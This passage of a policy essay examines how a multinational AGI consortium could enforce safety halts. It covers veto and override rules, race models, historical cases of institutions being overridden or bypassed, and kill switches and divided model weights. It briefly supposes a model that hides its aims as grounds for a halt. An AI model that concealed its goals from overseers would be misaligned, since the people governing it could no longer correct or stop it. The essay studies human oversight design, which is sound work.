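The argument against an absolute veto is only about the largest funder. Smaller funders might prefer one. If the United States could lift a halt with its own votes, as Forethought's draft treaty seems to allow, only an absolute veto would prevent that. The other founders would also receive much less of the profit from a faster project than the United States, but an accident could harm them just as badly.

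The founders besides the United States would be wrong to rely on the safety body for everything. It can stop a model that hides its aims, but it has no grounds to stop one that obeys the United States perfectly, even if the other founders fear such a model more. An absolute veto would also bind them, and a small country that had put its whole AI budget into the consortium might suffer more from a long halt than the United States, which could fall back on its own companies.

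Small states faced a similar choice at the San Francisco conference of 1945, where Australia and others tried to narrow the great powers' veto in the new United Nations. They accepted the veto after an American senator, Tom Connally, told them they could go home and say they had torn up the charter, and tore up a copy to make the point.

The eight smaller founders are in a stronger bargaining position, since they include the Netherlands and other countries that supply the chip industry. Forethought suggests that they form a coalition before they approach the United States. They could ask for an absolute veto and settle for an override that needs several of their votes, which is close to what the United States accepted in Intelsat. They could also gain leverage from hosting half the computing power. If each host country had a regulator like ITER's, the regulator could halt work in that country's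 data centres whatever the board decided, although the United States could continue with the machines on its own territory.

They would have to bargain early. Forethought notes that the United States might depend less on its allies if it built its own chip industry, or once it had bought enough chips to develop AGI.

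## Would governments obey a halt in a crisis or a race?

A government that signs an absolute veto can still break it. According to the abandonment argument, there is always a point at which governments would do so, because the harm they expect from obeying a halt can keep rising while the harm from breaking one stays much the same. If the funding states restart a halted run against the rules, their partners trust them less, some engineers resign and parliaments ask questions. Governments can roughly estimate that damage in advance. The harm from obeying has no obvious limit, because it depends on what a rival might do if it builds AGI first.

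Suppose the nine states in the invented case would lose 100 points by breaking the charter and 1,000 points by losing the race. They would break the halt once they believed that obeying it raised their chance of losing the race by more than 10 percentage points. If they thought a rival with AGI could disarm them, and put the loss at 10,000 points, the threshold would fall to one percentage point. The remaining lead also matters, because another week of waiting may well decide the race when the rival is 10 days behind but rarely will when it is 90 days behind.

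Timing adds to the pressure. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that the risk of domination by a stronger opponent is immediate, while the risk from a misaligned model is in the future. A minister who expects to leave office next year may care more about the immediate one.

The argument is weak where it assumes that breaking the rule would do limited harm. If the model does hide its aims, restarting it could harm the governments more than losing the race would. The argument therefore applies mainly to governments that don't believe their experts, or that believe them but think the rival's model is at least as dangerous. It also doesn't show that a particular halt will reach the breaking point. A 30-day halt with a 90-day lead may stay well short of it.

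### Races and crises

A halt lets a rival gain during a race, and in a crisis it may keep governments from using the best tool against an urgent threat. For example, a cyberattack might shut down power grids in several of the nine states while the safety body is withholding permission to deploy a model that could find the flaw the attackers exploited.

A race mostly puts governments under pressure to keep training. That pressure builds over months, so they have time to vote, and the rival might agree to slow down too. A crisis mostly creates pressure to deploy, and it may be over before a 30-day wait ends, which makes the wait equivalent to an absolute veto. But governments that obey the halt for two weeks may no longer want the override once the crisis has passed, whereas in a race they will probably want it more as time goes on.

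Requiring a supermajority for an override is likely to restrain governments least in a crisis, because a shared threat makes allies more likely to vote together. A rule that governments must publish their reasons may be weakened more by a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will promote secrecy, which makes the risks harder to debate in public.

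### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition reduces caution. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

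A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. The enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners, because a team that gives up all its safety adds only one point to its score.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The result depends on what the teams know:

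- If no team knows any capability, even its own, they all choose *s* = µ/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take fewer precautions.
- If everyone knows every capability, the leading team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. With two teams, the chances of disaster are as follows.

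| Importance of skill (µ) | Enmity (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when the technology rewards skill. More teams usually make it more dangerous. With five teams, the figures in the second row become 60%, 67% and 67%. But when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because a larger field is less likely to produce a weak winner. In the last row, going from two teams to five lowers the middle figure from 4.7% to 4.0%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, as they do in a consortium.

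Surprisingly, teams in every row are safest when they know no one's capability, not even their own. A team that knows only that it is very capable expects to win, so it can be careful. If it then learns that a rival is close behind, it has to take fewer precautions to stay ahead. Learning that the rival is far behind lets it be more careful, but when skill matters a lot, close races are common enough to outweigh this. When skill matters less and enmity is low, as in the fourth row, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

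With a rival estimated to be 90 days behind, the nine states fall in the last column, where the leader's caution depends on its lead. Suppose a 90-day lead counts as 0.6 points in the model and enmity is 1. The consortium chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster. If a new briefing halves the estimated lead, the risk rises to 70%, even though the consortium's own AI model hasn't changed. If enmity were 0.5, the original lead would be enough for complete safety.

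### What later models change

In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. The first of two states wins with probability e^(*mk*₁)/(e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)), where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are each state's capability minus its safety, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 in *k* gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and an 88% chance if *m* is 20.

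This mostly reverses the result about information. Public knowledge of capabilities is now less risky than private knowledge, except when a small lead is highly decisive. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the corner-cutting by states that discover they are close. Whether a consortium should want to know its rival's progress therefore depends on how much a short lead is worth, which is one of the main disputes about AGI.

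A wrong estimate can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Albert Einstein, who had urged the United States to take the atomic bomb seriously, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

A long lead may not be safe either if the states are bitter enemies. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a moderately hostile state that has fallen behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and his co-authors report that the same research finds a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. In the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The players weren't governments, but a consortium that had used up its lead might feel similar pressure.

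In newer models, competitors can slow down and react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety. If the danger is small, the only equilibrium the paper finds is a race. If it is large, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is, where the leader waits for safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen. Hidden progress makes pacing harder because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

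*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop only once. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. But if each firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may keep going until disaster. If they also distrust each other enough, they always keep going until disaster. Quick detection usually helps, though it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

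The abandonment argument assumes the rival carries on during a halt. These models suggest a rival might stop too, if it believed the danger was serious and could see that the consortium had really stopped. The consortium would lose that chance if it kept the halt secret.

A halt by one side alone may achieve much less than a joint one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Racing laboratories take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they take 69 months, and the chance is about 4%. If only one laboratory follows the slower rule, its rivals slow down only part of the way. The percentages come from assumptions, not measurements, but they give delegates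 a reasonable case that obeying alone won't make the world safe. A halt would still protect against the consortium's own model.

Some researchers dispute that racing is rational. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against a state's own interest because it makes its opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If governments accepted these arguments, they might obey a halt without much pressure from the charter. Neither paper models a charter or a safety body, though, so evidence on whether governments obey such institutions under pressure has to come from actual cases.

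### Five days at OpenAI

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the nonprofit's directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman returned after five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

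In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman thanked Microsoft's leaders for being ready to welcome everyone and noted that the company had not lost a single employee. The threat to leave had worked without anyone leaving. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, changed sides within days. He testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026).

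Altman's dismissal from OpenAI was not a safety halt. A law firm reviewed it for a committee of the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published, the review found that the old directors had acted within their discretion and had dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that they had rushed, giving key stakeholders no notice and Altman no chance to respond. The new board had an interest in the outcome, but former director Helen Toner also testified that the reason was a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight.

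The case is still useful as a test of formal authority. If employees had held the votes, a supermajority requirement would not have prevented the reversal, since about nine in ten had signed the letter. A waiting period before the dismissal would have allowed a proper inquiry. A fuller explanation might have helped most, because the directors said publicly only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, which gave employees little to weigh against their jobs and shares. A safety body that demands reasons from governments should therefore also publish its own quickly when it orders a halt, as far as secrecy allows.

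A government can't lose its whole civil service to a competitor in a weekend, as a company can lose its employees, and it can change the law. But a consortium would also depend on engineers whom others want to hire. Its largest funder, with big AI companies at home, might be able to make them the kind of offer that Microsoft made to OpenAI's staff.

### Promises that companies changed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised in their safety policies to stop under certain conditions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development of a model with "critical" capabilities, such as fully automated AI research, until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders, who are overseen by a board committee, can reject its advice.

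OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company "may adjust" its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's.

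This clause is close to an override with a published-reasons rule. It requires a release, so a rival that is merely catching up doesn't trigger it. But it requires no waiting period or supermajority, and the company judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. If several companies had similar clauses, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company, much as the teams in the 2013 race model gradually reduce their safety. A 30-day wait and an outside vote would slow this but wouldn't remove the incentive. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

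An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged that showing that a model is safe might require research breakthroughs. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the company took this to imply a commitment to pause if capabilities got ahead of the evidence of safety. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. The new policy provides for a delay mainly when Anthropic believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

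Chris Painter of the evaluation organisation METR found the change understandable but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic still chose to delay a training run in November 2026, so dropping the commitment did not end its restraint. But if a promise applies only to the leader, every company that thinks it is second has a reason to continue.

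Publishing its reasons didn't stop Anthropic from making the change. A waiting period probably wouldn't have either, because no halt was in force and the company could have waited. A supermajority requirement would have mattered only if people outside the company had held some of the votes. The consortium's governments could similarly amend the charter during a calm period, before there is any halt to override.

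### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would make the rubber rings in the boosters' joints too stiff to seal properly. They wanted a temperature of at least 53°F (12°C), as on the coldest launch so far, but the forecast was for a freezing night.

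NASA managers objected strongly to Thiokol's advice not to launch, although one said he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's team asked for a private discussion, which lasted about half an hour. A senior executive told the head of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch, while their engineers still opposed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

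NASA put pressure on Thiokol, a supplier that wanted to keep its business, and the company withdrew its advice against launching Challenger without anyone overruling it. Thiokol's head of engineering later testified that he had felt he had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally he had to prove it was safe. The pressure came from a schedule, not from a rival or an emergency, which suggests that managers can give way even without a race to AGI.

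Requiring a supermajority of the four managers would have made no difference, since they ended up agreeing. If the engineers had voted too, the vote would probably have gone against launching. Waiting for warmer weather would probably have saved this flight, but it would not have fixed the joint's faulty design.

Thiokol gave NASA written reasons for launching Challenger, in a signed statement that called the temperature data inconclusive. But the statement went to the managers who had been pressing for a launch. A presidential commission later found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know Thiokol had originally advised against launching. If a rule had required that those officials receive both the original advice and the signed statement, they could have asked why Thiokol changed its mind in one evening.

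### The nuclear test moratorium

In late 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty. They had no binding agreement and no inspectors. The last test before the pause was a Soviet one on 3 November 1958, and none of the three exploded another bomb for almost three years. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

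At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb on 1 September and dozens more by early November, including the largest ever. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet test. In March 1962, President Kennedy said the country would not again accept a moratorium without inspection.

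This case combined a race with a crisis. The moratorium lasted as long as it did partly because stopping set both sides back by a similar amount, so neither was simply falling behind. It ended when one government had secretly prepared to gain from moving first. That fits Fudenberg and Koh's work, in which hidden progress makes restraint harder to maintain.

No voting rule would have mattered, because each government decided for itself. Publishing reasons didn't restrain the Soviet Union either. It blamed Western military preparations and tested on the day that leaders of non-aligned countries, many of whom had campaigned against testing, were gathering in Belgrade. A long notice period would have removed much of the surprise, but surprise was part of what the Soviet government wanted, so it might have ignored the requirement.

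The three governments nevertheless signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned all tests except those underground. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it lets members leave on three months' notice, and none of the three has done so. The right to leave may have made the treaty easier to keep. The exception for underground tests also made it easier, because it let them go on developing weapons.

### A safety body that held

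In autumn 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came under pressure to authorise a Covid vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November. It wanted companies to follow at least half of their trial volunteers for two months after the last dose, to catch most side effects. In September it sent the White House draft guidance with this standard, and the White House held it up. President Trump suggested that the stricter standard was a political move and said he might not approve it.

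On 6 October, the FDA published the standard in a briefing paper for its outside advisers. The White House cleared the guidance the same day. Ten days later, Pfizer, one of the leading manufacturers, announced that it would not apply for authorisation before the third week of November. It applied on 20 November. The FDA's advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour on 10 December, and the agency authorised the vaccine the next day.

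The government could lawfully have bypassed the FDA. The law gives the health secretary the power to authorise a vaccine in an emergency, and he had delegated that power to the FDA but could have taken it back. He would have had to do so in public, weeks before an election, and with no manufacturer's application to approve. The chief executives of nine manufacturers had already promised not to apply until large trials had shown their vaccines to be safe and effective. They needed the public to trust the vaccines, because people could refuse one they thought politicians had rushed.

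An AGI consortium might have less help from its staff and customers than the FDA had. A government could use a military AI model that the public distrusted, whereas a vaccine is of little use if people refuse it. The FDA also had the advantage that its approval was required, so its standard stayed in force while everyone else delayed.

The pressure was also weaker than it looked. Pfizer had no result on effectiveness until 9 November, after the election, and it reached the two-month mark for safety data soon afterwards, so the standard probably delayed a working vaccine by only days or weeks. A year's delay, with more than a thousand Americans dying each day, would have been a much harder test.

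Of the three conditions on an override, publication mattered most here, though the safety body did the publishing. The FDA published its standard before any company had applied, which made it hard for the White House to relax the standard without explaining why. Requiring several officials to agree would have added protection if the secretary had tried to take back the power. A 30-day waiting period starting in early October would have lasted past election day.

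### Does an override protect the institution or invite its use?

These cases are evidence about whether an override keeps governments from abandoning the safety body, as Lohmann's theory suggests, or tempts them to lift halts they would otherwise have tolerated.

OpenAI's old board offers some support for the first view. Its opponents had no way to appeal its decision, so they threatened to resign en masse, and most of the directors who had made the decision lost their seats. The test ban treaty also fits this view, since it has an exit and has survived. Anthropic's policy is evidence against it. The company added an exception for less cautious rivals in October 2024 but still dropped its wider commitment to pause within a year and a half. EU finance ministers also kept the institution but weakened the constraint when they suspended deficit procedures against France and Germany in 2003.

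Whether a halt holds seems to depend on how easily and privately someone can get out of it. Thiokol's managers needed half an hour and no outside vote. Anthropic could rewrite its own policy. Leaving the test ban takes three months and a public statement, and the US health secretary would have had to overrule his scientists in front of voters. However, the last two arrangements also faced less pressure, so the cases can't show how much of the difference was due to the rules.

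Six cases are too few to estimate how often governments would obey, and most of them are here because they became famous. Few people would know about Thiokol's advice if Challenger had landed safely, and a safety body that halts something without resistance rarely makes the news. For example, the French regulator kept ITER from welding its reactor vessel for almost four years, and including that case would double the number of clear successes. In none of the cases did a government have to decide whether to obey a halt on AGI with a rival close behind.

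Whether a consortium should choose an absolute or a delaying veto depends on how long its governments would obey an absolute one. If the nine governments would break an absolute veto on day 20, a 15-day delaying veto that they obeyed would give nearly as much protection, and the safety body would still exist to order the next halt. If they would have obeyed an absolute veto for 200 days, the 15-day limit would give up most of the protection and gain nothing in return. The founders will have to guess how long the governments would obey, and they may learn only a little from early halts over minor faults.

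## Ending a halt without using the override

A government that wants to restart a halted run will compare the override with every other way of restarting it. If dismissing three experts takes a week, while an override takes 30 days, six votes and a signed statement, it will probably dismiss the experts. An override rule therefore works only if every way around it is hard, and harder than the override itself. The easiest workaround limits how much the rule can restrain a government. If the difficulty of dissolving the safety body is 20 points, that of an override is 8, and that of leaving a seat empty is 3, a government can avoid the override by leaving the seat empty.

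| Way round the override | Who can do it | What happens to the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the experts | Whoever appoints or dismisses them | New experts lift it |
| Leave seats empty | Anyone who can block an appointment | The body can't renew it or order another |
| Cut the budget | Whoever pays | Testing stops, which weakens the case for the halt |
| Amend the charter | States with enough votes to amend | Lifting it becomes easier |
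| Narrow what counts as a halt | Whoever interprets the rules | Work resumes under another name |
| Withdraw | Any single state | The state carries on elsewhere |
| Take over a data centre | The state where it stands | The machines restart |

Only the last of these has to break the rules.

### Empty seats at the WTO

The World Trade Organization's appeal court, the Appellate Body, has seven seats, and each appeal needs three judges. Governments appoint the judges by consensus, so any one government can block an appointment. The United States blocked every appointment from 2017, and by December 2019 too few judges were left to hear a new appeal. Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration did not reverse the policy.

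On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, to start filling the seats. The United States refused again. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States argued that the court had created rights and obligations not in the agreements, and said it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

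When an appeals court has no judges, the losing side can block a panel's ruling by appealing, because the ruling doesn't take effect while an appeal is pending. The United States did this at the World Trade Organization in January 2023 with the rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs. It did so again in February 2026 with a ruling on tax credits, as Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

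The WTO had no usable override. Its members can reject an Appellate Body report only if they all agree, including the country that won. The United States couldn't reverse a ruling it thought mistaken, but it could single-handedly disable the Appellate Body by blocking appointments. If two thirds of the members had been able to set a ruling aside, the United States could have asked for a vote instead. It would probably have lost most of those votes, though, so it might have blocked the appointments anyway.

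Requiring broad agreement on appointments stops a majority from choosing only lenient experts, but makes it easier for a minority to leave seats empty. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires two thirds of its council to appoint the Director-General, who serves four years. Six of the 15 governments could block a successor, and the article that creates the post has no provision for the old Director-General to stay on. Since only the Director-General can tighten limits in an emergency, those six could disable that power once the term ends.

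Most of this problem goes away if experts automatically stay in office until their successors arrive, because a government that blocks an appointment then just keeps the expert it already has.

### A safety board with one member

The US Energy Department must answer advice from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). DNFSB's *Enabling Legislation* (2016) let members serve until their successors took office. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress ended this in most cases in a defence act for 2020. Under the current law, reproduced in DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023), a member whose term has expired can stay only if the Board would otherwise lose its quorum of three.

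That exception did not apply when the Board most needed it. The chair, Joyce Connery, retired at the start of 2025, leaving two members, too few for a quorum (ExchangeMonitor, *With Connery departure, DNFSB slips to 2 members, loses quorum*, 2025). Thomas Summers's term ended on 18 October, and he couldn't stay on to save the quorum because the Board had already lost it (ExchangeMonitor, *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38*). That left Patricia Lee as the only member (Shetty, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, 2025).

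The old rule would have kept Summers in office. A second member would have been useful even without a quorum, because the chair can make recommendations for up to a year after the Board loses its quorum, but only if another member agrees. From 18 October there was no other member, and the one-year period ended in early 2026.

This happened without any dismissals. One member retired, another's term ended, and neither was replaced. The law requires the president to nominate a replacement within 180 days of the end of a term or explain the delay to a Senate committee, and then to report every 90 days until he nominates someone. This published-reasons rule has not filled the empty seats, and in July 2026 Lee was still signing the Board's letters alone.

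A consortium's charter could keep existing halts in force and bar any new training run or deployment whenever vacancies left the safety body without a quorum. Governments that wanted to continue would have to fill the empty seats, but they would have a reason to choose people who agreed with them.

### Dismissing the experts

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American civilian reactors, has this kind of leverage because a government that wants new reactors needs its approval. In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, one of its five members. Hanson was the first commissioner fired since the agency's creation in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

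The e-mail dismissing Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (Michigan Public, *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). Hanson said the dismissal was contrary to existing law (Los Angeles Times, *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety*, 2025), but he did not challenge it.

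The commission kept its quorum of three and had five members again by late December, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026). One of the two new members, Ho Nieh, soon became chair, and E&E News' *Trump replaces NRC chair as he remakes agency* reports that Republicans now have a 3–2 majority. The administration refilled the agency whose approval it needed but left the defence board, which can only advise, with one member. Two agencies are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this difference if governments worry about an empty regulator only when it delays their plans.

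A body can also lose its decision-makers while keeping its staff and funding. In July 2025 the White House dismissed seven members of the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, which reviews the Energy Department's work on radioactive waste. Only the chair remained, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Review board cut down to 1 member* (2025), though the board kept its staff and funding.

American law now gives such experts little protection. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot limit the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss the members of dozens of similar agencies at will. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) report in *Supreme Court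 hands Trump new power over independent agencies* that critics fear he could use the ruling against the nuclear regulator.

The Court made an exception the same day for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". A new AI safety agency would have no such tradition. The Court did not decide what protection Congress can give to some specialised courts, or whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials appointed by agency heads.

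The ruling weakens Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a US project overseen by a board with legal authority to forbid training. Such a board would very likely exercise executive power in the Court's sense, so the president could dismiss members who refused to end a halt. He would still need the board's votes to restart the run. If the law required four votes from a board of five, even when seats were empty, he would have to find replacements the Senate would confirm. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums and supermajority votes as partial substitutes for job protection, but warns that they can keep an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

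The ruling concerns officers of the US government, so it wouldn't directly apply to experts whom several states appoint under a treaty. It would matter if the United States hosted the consortium and the host country's regulator held the veto, as at ITER. A treaty could instead let a panel of judges remove experts, and only for misconduct. It could also stagger their terms. If five experts serve five years each and one seat opens every year, governments have to wait at least two years from the first vacancy to replace a majority, much longer than the 90-day lead in the invented case.

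### Money and definitions

Cutting a safety body's budget is slower than dismissing its members, but easier to present as routine administration. A safety body can also lose its funding by accident. When federal funding lapsed in late 2025, the Energy Department sent home most of the federal staff who oversee its nuclear weapons work, while contractors continued nuclear operations. Lee (2026) wrote to the Energy Secretary that this had not happened before in recent history. Her board kept working, but if its money had also run out, the contractors could have continued with even less supervision.

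To protect the safety body's funding, the funding states could pay three years of its budget into an account they can't draw on before a training run begins. The If Anyone Builds It draft instead assesses each member's contribution on a fixed scale. This makes bargaining harder, but a member could still pay late, and the governments would still adopt the budget. A charter could also link the safety body's budget to the training budget, so that training has to stop if the safety body runs out of money.

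Governments can also narrow what the experts are allowed to judge, without changing the experts or their budget. In 2026 the Energy Department refused to give the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board a schedule of upcoming nuclear experiments, saying it went beyond the board's "specific mission and operational focus". The board replied that the experiments were hazardous work within its remit. The department also approved permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety requirements for two projects at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons, and refused to show the board the technical reviews behind them.

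Loosening the standard has a similar effect, because a regulator that faithfully applies looser rules will find less to stop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is revising 47 sets of regulations under an executive order. It proposes to replace the requirement that operators keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with defined thresholds. In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) supported making the rules more efficient but asked whether the agency had adequately assessed the combined effect on safety.

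In the invented case, the nine governments could reclassify the rest of the training run as an "evaluation", or decide that a halt is justified only if the model has already caused harm. The charter should let the safety body decide what falls within its power, with an appeal to judges. New standards should apply only to runs that start after the standards are adopted.

### Amending the charter

Suppose nine states have one vote each, and lifting a halt takes six votes but amending the charter takes only five. Five governments that want to restart the run don't have the votes to override the halt, but they can amend the charter to lower the threshold to five and then lift the halt the same day. The effective threshold is therefore five. With the invented probabilities used earlier for the supermajority rule, a threshold of five instead of six raises the share of justified halts that governments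 lift from 10% to 27%.

If amendments also take six votes, fewer than six states can't end a halt by changing the rules, but six could still vote on the first day to abolish the 30-day wait. An amendment therefore needs at least as many votes and as long a wait as an override, and the reasons for it must be published, as they are for an override. An amendment also shouldn't apply to a halt already in force.

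Forethought's draft treaty sets a higher threshold for amendments than for resuming a run, so the United States wouldn't need an amendment to end a halt.

A majority can also change a rule by reinterpreting it. The US Senate's rules required 60 votes to end debate on a nomination and two thirds of those voting to end debate on a rule change. In November 2013, the Democratic majority voted 52 to 48 to overturn the presiding officer's reading of the nomination rule. From then on, a simple majority was enough for most nominations, although the text hadn't changed. Republicans extended the new reading to Supreme Court nominations in 2017. In a consortium, judges should settle disputes about the charter's meaning, because a board that settles them by simple majority can lower any voting threshold in the charter.

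### Leaving, or taking the machines

A state that can't change the rules may leave the project. A notice period like the one in Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can delay this but not prevent it. Forethought relies on trade restrictions to deter states from leaving. A country outside the project that trains frontier models without permission would be shut out of AI-related trade, a threat that would worry New Zealand more than the United States. Enforcing the agreement also takes two thirds of the votes, and the draft doesn't bar the accused state from voting, so the United States could block penalties against itself while it remained a member. The EU's rule on fines for euro countries avoids this by excluding the country concerned from the vote.

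The United States might not bother to leave the consortium, because half the project's computing power would be on its territory. Owners have limited power over property in another country. In July 1956, Egypt nationalised the mainly British- and French-owned company that ran the Suez Canal and took over its offices the same evening. Most of the canal's foreign ship pilots left that September, but Egypt kept traffic moving with those who stayed and new recruits. Britain and France invaded that autumn but failed to get the canal back.

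### Kill switches and divided weights

To prevent such a takeover, Forethought would give every founder access to kill switches and divide the encrypted model weights so that six of the nine founders must agree before anyone can use the weights. Both protections could also help enforce a safety halt.

If the United States restarted a halted run alone, any of the other eight founders could switch the machines off. If six founders broke a halt together, they would hold enough parts of the key to decrypt the weights, but any of the other three could still switch the machines off.

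Each protection has a physical weakness. The host controls the building, so its engineers could try to disconnect the switch. Machines that need regular permission from abroad to keep running would be harder to take over, but a broken connection would also stop them. Dividing the weights protects a saved copy of the model, but the machines need a usable copy during a run, and a host that seized the building before the halt took effect might keep it. The United States could also train a new model on its half of the machines, though that would take time. These protections may only be able to delay the end of a halt.

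Divided model weights can also block a lawful override, because any four founders who lose a weighted vote could refuse to decrypt the model. To prevent this, the charter's threshold for an override and the technical threshold for decryption have to match.

The switches create a larger problem, because they let each founder stop a run alone. A founder could use its switch over a trade dispute, or to stop a run that the others had just lawfully restarted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the nine founders has an independent 5% chance of misusing its switch each year. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 37%. If using the switches requires two founders, the chance that at least two would want to misuse them in the same year is about 7%.

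But requiring two founders also weakens enforcement. Few allies would be eager to shut down an American data centre. If each of the other eight has a 20% chance of acting, there is an 83% chance that at least one acts but only a 50% chance that at least two do. Both figures would be lower if the United States could put pressure on all eight at once.

The charter could safely let a single founder switch off the machines while a halt is in force, because nobody is supposed to be running them then. If the governments had lawfully lifted the halt, or the safety body had never ordered one, two founders would have to agree to switch the machines off, and the machines would restart after three days unless the safety body found a reason to keep them off.
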